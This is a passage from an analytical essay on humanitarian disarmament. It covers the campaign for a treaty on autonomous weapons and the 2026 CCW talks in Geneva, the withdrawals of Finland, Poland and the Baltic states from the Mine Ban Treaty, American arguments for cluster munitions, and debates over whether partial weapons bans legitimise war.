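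His caution seems right. A landmine survivor generally knows what caused the injury, but someone hit by a drone may never learn whether a distant operator or software chose the target. If help depended on the answer, a hospital would need a military investigation to decide who qualified, and two neighbours with identical injuries might have different rights. General duties towards disabled people apply whatever caused the injury, so a new treaty may have a smaller gap to fill than the landmine and cluster munition treaties did.

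Bolton and Nash wrote in 2010 that the people a weapon harms should drive the effort to ban it. Because autonomous weapons have had few victims, academics and professional campaigners have had to do most of the campaigning against them.

### Criticism from allies of the campaign

The most thorough criticism of the landmine model comes from people who want a treaty. In 2019, Elvira Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, and Sauer challenged the campaign's choice of argument. They then compared the campaign with those against anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it was copying methods that had suited other weapons.

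The ban on blinding lasers shows that a campaign can succeed without many casualties to point to. Governments agreed on it before the weapons were in general use. The International Committee of the Red Cross had prepared for it by holding four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and did little to mobilise the public. It helped that everyone could imagine going blind, and that the weapon had a single, recognisable effect. The landmine campaigners, by contrast, had photographs of amputees, figures from field hospitals and studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

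Autonomy is much harder to campaign against because it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The same drone might fly under remote control in the morning and choose its own targets in the afternoon, yet look identical. This makes it hard to tell the public or a treaty inspector which weapons are objectionable. Autonomy also does not cause a typical injury, such as a lost foot or burnt eyes, since the drone may carry the same explosive in both modes. The phrase "killer robots" attracts the press, but it also makes the problem sound like science fiction, which helps governments that call the talks premature.

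Campaigners have relied heavily on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, shared that concern but thought it a poor basis for a ban, because the objection no longer holds if the machines improve. Opponents of a ban already make this point, and campaigners end up arguing about hypothetical future software. The claim also implies that machines may kill any number of soldiers as long as they don't harm civilians.

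They recommended putting human dignity first. On this view, a machine that kills people reduces them to data points, which wrongs soldiers as much as civilians. Bolton had already made part of this argument. The 2012 call insisted that killing should be a human decision, and his 2020 article for ICRAC quotes Asaro on "the right not to be killed by a machine". He still holds to the other argument, though, and his history of automated weapons is mostly about the civilians they harmed.

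Dignity has problems as a foundation too. It has no agreed definition, and a sceptic may say that a soldier is just as dead whether a person or a machine fired. Rosert and Sauer reply that the laws of war use the term "unnecessary suffering", which is also vague. They add that a society in which nobody bears the burden of killing may lose its restraint. That is a serious worry, but it applies to other weapons as well, since a gunner who shells a map reference does not see the people there as individuals either.

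In 2019 Sauer and Rosert held that leaving the decision to kill to algorithms was unacceptable "under any circumstances". In a 2024 essay, Sauer defended the smart anti-tank mine, partly because armies already accept machine decisions of this kind. But tanks have crews, three people in the case of a T-72. If letting a machine kill soldiers in the open violates their dignity, it is hard to see why letting one kill them inside a tank does not. Bolton's original red line is more consistent, though it would rule out a mine that is safer for civilians than the existing kind.

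The two sides nearly agree on what a treaty should require. Rosert and Sauer proposed a general duty to maintain meaningful human control instead of a ban on a class of weapon, and they acknowledged that the campaign had begun to adopt the idea in 2019. Bolton called for the same duty in his 2021 paper, but he also wants prohibitions, which would be useful if negotiators can describe the forbidden weapons by how they operate. Sauer considers a blanket ban impossible but says governments "most definitely should" write human control into a binding agreement.

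The remaining difference is about where to negotiate. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners not to leave the CCW as the landmine and cluster munition campaigns had. At the time, only 30 CCW members supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and no government had taken the lead as Canada did on mines and Norway on cluster munitions. They suggested challenging the CCW's habit of deciding by consensus instead, since the convention does not strictly forbid majority votes. Bolton had also been willing to accept a CCW protocol, but in 2020 he accused the big military powers of "abusing the rule of consensus" to stall.

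### The talks in Geneva

Support for negotiations has grown a great deal since then. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiating "an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the call.

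Those figures overstate support for a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) cites EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey were among the states that resisted binding rules the following month. None of the four had voted against the October resolution.

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed writing a draft protocol within a year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a 2028 deadline, and a clear majority at first supported a binding protocol by then. Russia objected to the agenda on the opening day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally. The United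 States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at around two in the morning on the final night, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Magnus Løvold is not a neutral observer, since he writes for Lex International, a law advocacy group whose founder, Beatrice Fihn, criticised the outcome. But *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had refused the word "negotiate".

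Under the decision of 21 November, members will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, and a group of experts will report in 2028. Members left open whether the instrument will be binding. Thöni expects the work to distinguish weapons that the laws of war forbid from those they only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called it a "watered-down mandate".

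The outcome weakens the case for reforming the CCW from inside. Members who wanted to vote by majority would first have to overcome Russia's resistance to voting, and Russia had been willing to hold up the agenda. Even if they succeeded, a protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it, as would a treaty made elsewhere. The military powers would still attend CCW meetings, but it is not clear how much that helps if they attend in order to delay.

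Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now negotiate elsewhere. They are better placed to do so than when Rosert and Sauer advised against it. Seven governments have endorsed a joint proposal, and Norway has called for a strong mandate to negotiate. But Stanciuc reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving without an agreement. These countries are among the most likely to host separate talks, and in November they preferred a weak agreement that included everyone.

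They could also use the General Assembly, which can decide by vote and adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Bolton hinted at this option in 2025, when he told delegates in New York that their discussion of neglected issues showed "the potential value of this forum". A treaty from the Assembly would get around Russia's veto, but Russia and the United States could still refuse to join. Their absence would matter more than it did for landmines, which had little strategic value. An autonomous weapon can react faster than one that waits for a remote operator, so an army that expects to face them has a strong reason to want its own.

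## Whether the bans hold when states feel threatened

Many states that joined the Mine Ban Treaty gave up a weapon they did not expect to need. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that expectation for its neighbours, and in 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland became the first countries to leave the treaty. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. If states keep such bans only while they feel safe, the bans will do little for civilians in the wars where civilians need them most.

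### Why five states left the Mine Ban Treaty

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025. They wrote in the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern border. They wanted to show that they would use "every necessary measure", and they promised to keep observing the laws of war. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence called the recommendation a "strategic message".

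The ministers did not explain what mines would add on the battlefield, and Estonia's military saw no need for them. According to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommend withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention* (2025), Defence Minister Hanno Pevkur had no plans to develop, stockpile or use anti-personnel mines. He backed withdrawal because he thought the region's countries should decide together. Estonia's withdrawal was mainly a signal to Russia and an act of solidarity with neighbouring countries.

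Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine. Sydorenko and Ivasiv (2025), in *Security vs. Norms*, describe this as a dangerous asymmetry for the countries bordering Russia. They also note that many governments in Central and Eastern Europe had seen the treaty as a gateway to NATO and the EU. A government that joined the treaty for that reason has less cause to stay once it belongs to both. Swissinfo adds that the withdrawals came when Europeans doubted whether they could rely on the United States.

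Finland made the fullest military case for withdrawal. It had joined the treaty only in 2012, and by 2015 it had destroyed about a million anti-personnel mines. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä* (2025), the bill that asked parliament to approve withdrawal, describes how the army had used them. Soldiers laid them among anti-tank mines and other obstacles so that enemy engineers could not easily clear a path. The mines also slowed infantry, covered ground that the defenders could not see, and were simple enough for a large conscript army to use.

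When Finland gave up anti-personnel mines, it spent about 200 million euros on replacements, including modern anti-tank mines, directional charges, drones and night-vision equipment. The government considers those purchases a success but says they could not replace everything a mine does. A mine can keep an enemy off a piece of ground for a long time, and soldiers who suspect mines are present become afraid to move. It also works without anyone there to fire it. The Finnish government counts this as a military advantage, while Bolton's main objection to mines is that nobody decides to fire them.

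The government also explained why it had changed its mind. A working group concluded in 2003 that mines would matter less if Finland stopped planning for a large-scale invasion. In 2012 the government officially rated the threat of large-scale force as small, but by 2024 its policy required the country to be ready for a full-scale war lasting years. Defence Minister Antti Häkkänen told the Finnish Parliament that Russia was still using infantry in large numbers in Ukraine. Officials said they would not lay mines in peacetime, according to The Barents Observer.

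### Ukraine and the American case for cluster munitions

A member can leave the Mine Ban Treaty on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Finland could therefore leave, but Ukraine, which was at war, could not. According to Counter-IED Report's *Finland*, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy nevertheless signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, calling it a necessary step given Russian tactics. In July, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic considers the suspension unlawful.

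Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law from Challenges to Mine* (2025) accepts that Russia threatens Ukraine's existence but objects that the suspension makes civilian casualties more likely. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* argues that members' commitment is unconditional and so holds even when they are in danger. The rule on withdrawal is meant to stop a government from dropping its promise when it is most tempted to. But it also gives a threatened country a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as Russia's neighbours did.

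The United States never joined either treaty, and its case for cluster munitions predates the war in Ukraine. Groves and Bromund (2011) set out that case in *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A cluster munition can hit targets spread over an area, such as a column of armour or aircraft parked in the open. Without it, an army would have to leave such targets alone or fire many large single warheads, which contain more explosive and are more dangerous if they fail to go off. They maintain that commanders can use cluster munitions lawfully, since the laws of war already require them to take precautions for civilians.

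Officials of both parties agreed with much of this. In 2008 Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defence secretary, warned that giving up the weapons would create "a credibility gap for indirect fire of area targets". In 2009 Harold Koh, a State Department lawyer under Barack Obama, said that the treaty was not fully compatible with American security interests.

Campaigners had replied that cluster munitions were weapons for the Cold War, when armies expected to face large tank formations. Groves and Bromund called that a guess about future wars, and the invasion of Ukraine has proved them right. Their confidence in better engineering has proved less justified. Gates promised that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than one per cent of their submunitions unexploded. The Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017, and the M85 had already performed much worse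 in Lebanon than in tests.

In July 2023 the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Ukraine would fire them on its own territory, much of it already mined, and its government could weigh the danger to its citizens against the danger of losing more land better than a foreign government could. But the farmers and children who later find the unexploded bomblets will have had little say in the decision.

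### Bolton's reply

Bolton answered the five governments in a 2025 article for the online magazine Inkstick, *Withdrawing from Mine Ban Treaty Would Be a Self-Inflicted Strategic Defeat*. He began with what he had seen as an aid worker, including Russian mines that erosion had exposed behind a flimsy fence on an Afghan road. But he then argued largely on security grounds, as his title suggests.

According to Bolton, the governments were relying on an outdated Soviet belief that huge minefields deter invasion. Soviet mines in Afghanistan did not defeat the mujahideen, though they maimed thousands of civilians, and Iraq's minefields barely delayed the American invasion of 2003. Russia has shown it will accept terrible losses, so a minefield would delay its army only briefly. It would also do nothing against aircraft or ships. Bolton accepts that mines may help in an ambush, but soldiers can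 instead use explosives they set off themselves, which the treaty permits because the victim does not trigger them.

He expects the people of the five countries to bear the harm, since mines mostly hurt civilians and those laid in North Africa during the Second World War still kill. He also thinks the treaty strategically benefits small states, which depend on international rules more than large ones do. He notes that four months earlier all five governments had joined an EU statement that called any use of anti-personnel mines "completely unacceptable".

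Bolton's historical examples don't fully answer Finland's argument. Finland wants to use anti-personnel mines with other weapons, and a minefield that failed to stop the American army in Iraq may still delay Russian infantry in a Finnish forest. The treaty allows anti-tank mines like those that helped Russia stop Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, which suggests that Finland can defend itself well with lawful weapons. The Finnish government would answer that anti-personnel mines make anti-tank mines harder for an enemy to remove. It also values command-detonated explosives, but someone has to be there to set them off.

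Other specialists share Bolton's doubts about the military benefit. The Stimson Center, an American security institute, thought that leaving the Mine Ban Treaty was "highly unlikely to provide a significant military advantage" to Poland and the Baltic states. SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish peace research organisation, expected Finland to gain a marginal advantage at most, because it was already among the best in the world at using obstacles to slow an attacker. It added that if Russia seized and mined Finnish land, Finland would badly need other treaty members' help to clear it. However, SaferGlobe relied on public information and lacked the Finnish general staff's knowledge of the country's war plans.

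Newer mines would still endanger civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) describes the self-destructing mines that the United States supplied to Ukraine. Some fail to self-destruct and others explode at unpredictable times, so clearing them is as dangerous and expensive as clearing older mines.

Estonia left the mine ban treaty even though its commander had already reached much the same conclusion as Bolton about the military usefulness of mines. Evidence that mines do not work has little effect on a government that is leaving to send a message.

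### What the treaty's record can show

Campaigners defend the treaty by citing the 55 million mines destroyed and 32 countries cleared under it. Destroying stocks is the treaty's clearest effect, and it lasts after a member leaves. Finland had only 15,591 mines at the end of 2023, kept for training in detection and clearance. NTD's *Finland to Start Acquiring Land Mines, Training Troops* (2026) reports that Finnish forces hope to receive their first new mines during 2027. Human Rights Watch says neither the United States nor any European country has produced anti-personnel mines since the 1990s, so Finland cannot reorder from an old supplier there.

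The 55 million figure does not measure how many injuries the treaty prevented. Mines in storage don't injure anyone, and some governments might never have laid theirs. The countries that joined were also probably already the least inclined to use mines.

Casualty figures are closer to what the movement cares about, but they are harder to interpret. The main source is the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). UN News reported its count of 6,279 casualties in 2024, the highest in four years, and said 90 per cent were civilians. Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges* reports 1,945 killed and an increase of nearly 500 on the previous year. These totals include people hurt by other explosives left over from war, which the treaty does not ban.

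The rise does not show that the treaty is failing. Counter-IED Report's *Myanmar* lists 2,029 casualties in Myanmar, 1,015 in Syria, 624 in Afghanistan and 293 in Ukraine. Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty, accounted for almost half the world total. Myanmar's figure had doubled in a year, an increase of about a thousand. The global figure rose by only half as much, so recorded casualties in the rest of the world combined must have fallen.

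The treaty doesn't account for all of that fall, either. Casualties also depend on where wars are fought, whether families are returning to mined areas and how much clearance donors pay for. The United States provided about a third of international funding for this work, although it stayed outside the treaty. After it cut its contribution, programmes ended in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe, according to *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* in The Financial Express. Casualties could rise in those countries even if every member obeyed the ban.

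How armies behave in war is better evidence of whether the norm holds, and the record is mixed. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since monitoring began in 1999, so a quarter of a century of stigma has not stopped it. Ukraine was a member of the Mine Ban Treaty when Russia invaded, and Human Rights Watch reports that it too has used anti-personnel mines, though the extent is unclear.

### The charge that bans legitimise war

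Other scholars criticise humanitarian disarmament for demanding too little. They argue that when governments ban a few especially hated weapons, they imply that the others are acceptable, and that this benefits rich countries most, since they can do without mines and present their guided bombs as humane. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, discusses this criticism and cites Neil Cooper, Marshall Beier, Anna Stavrianakis and the lawyer David Kennedy, among others. Piperides (2025), in *How international legal humanitarianism legitimises war and the deprivation of human life*, extends it to humanitarian law in general.

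There is some evidence for the charge. The cluster munitions ban exempts certain expensive weapons with sensors, and during the 2003 Iraq war the *Boston Globe* headlined an article about an arms manufacturer "Making a more humane bomb". The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* says that the country "remains committed to the humanitarian objectives" of the treaty it was leaving, which suggests that humanitarian language does not commit a government to very much.

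Petrova, a political scientist in Barcelona, replies that campaigners have used that language to challenge the armies that use it. She calls their method immanent critique, or judging an institution by the principles it claims to follow. Armies accept that they must not attack civilians or use methods that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians. They also accept the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Campaigners collected evidence from the field and asked whether mines and cluster munitions could meet these standards.

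Campaigners also quoted soldiers. In a review after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division called cluster munitions "losers" and "a Cold War relic" because so many had failed to explode, and Human Rights Watch quoted this in its campaign material. Petrova argues that such work opened decisions about weapons to public debate instead of leaving them to commanders and diplomats. She concludes that the treaties have restrained American policy and made it look less legitimate. Bolton similarly used the five governments' own words when he held them to their EU statement.

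The timing of American policy gives her argument some support. Gates set his one per cent limit on 19 June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference adopted the cluster munitions ban. But the restraint did not last, and the United States later shipped cluster munitions to Ukraine.

Petrova concedes that the campaigns did not fundamentally challenge the laws of war, which is much of the critics' complaint. The movement's later work answers them better, because its non-binding 2022 declaration on bombing in towns and cities concerns the ordinary weapons of powerful armies. The critics would also have to show that rejecting partial bans brings general disarmament closer. If it doesn't, rejecting them leaves mines in the ground and guided bombs as acceptable as before.

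### Arguing in the language of national security

The fourteen campaigners the Harvard clinic interviewed for its 2026 guide all still believed in the movement, but they described a difficult time. Donors had cut funding, and the United States had made it harder to get visas for meetings in New York. The guide also cites a February 2026 survey in which 68 per cent of Europeans thought their country was under threat.

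The clinic advises campaigners to keep their humanitarian focus but add national security arguments, because humanitarian ones "alone may not persuade policymakers and the public". It suggests arguing that limits on arms make conflicts less likely to escalate, and that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. The second argument is of little use in Finland or Poland, whose likely enemy never accepted the ban. The clinic's advice to lobby in national capitals seems more practical. Alma Taslidžan of the charity Humanity & Inclusion wanted campaigners to "speak less in Geneva and more in Nairobi and Brussels and DC".

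Many defenders of the Mine Ban Treaty already make both humanitarian and security arguments. In INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns*, the main coalitions called the anti-personnel mine "an indiscriminate weapon of limited military utility". Toombs (2026), in *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, defends the treaty on both grounds. The debate has spread to Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where some members of parliament want to withdraw. The ICRC replies in *Why Nordic governments must uphold the global ban on anti-personnel mines* (2026) that it is hard to see how leaving would make the region safer. Losing Norway would be particularly damaging because Bolton's coalitions depend on middle powers like it.

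Campaigners used military arguments in the 1990s too. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of how effective mines were, and an open letter to President Clinton appeared in the *New York Times* that April. But governments then were not expecting an invasion, and it was easier to persuade them that they could do without a weapon.

Defending a ban on the grounds that mines are useless is risky, because that defence fails if an army shows that they are useful. Campaigners also give up the advantage they had in the debate over cluster munitions, when they made governments prove their case. In a debate about whether mines would delay Russian infantry, campaigners have to prove that they would not, and defence ministries hold most of the evidence.

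Campaigners can hardly refuse to discuss security when parliaments ask about it. They can dispute the military value of mines but base the ban on the harm mines do, so that the case for the ban doesn't depend on winning that dispute. They would then have to say openly that the harm some weapons do to civilians outweighs their military usefulness. Finland would have to accept more under this argument than under the one in Bolton's article, because its soldiers might have to face extra danger to protect people who will walk over the same ground after the war.
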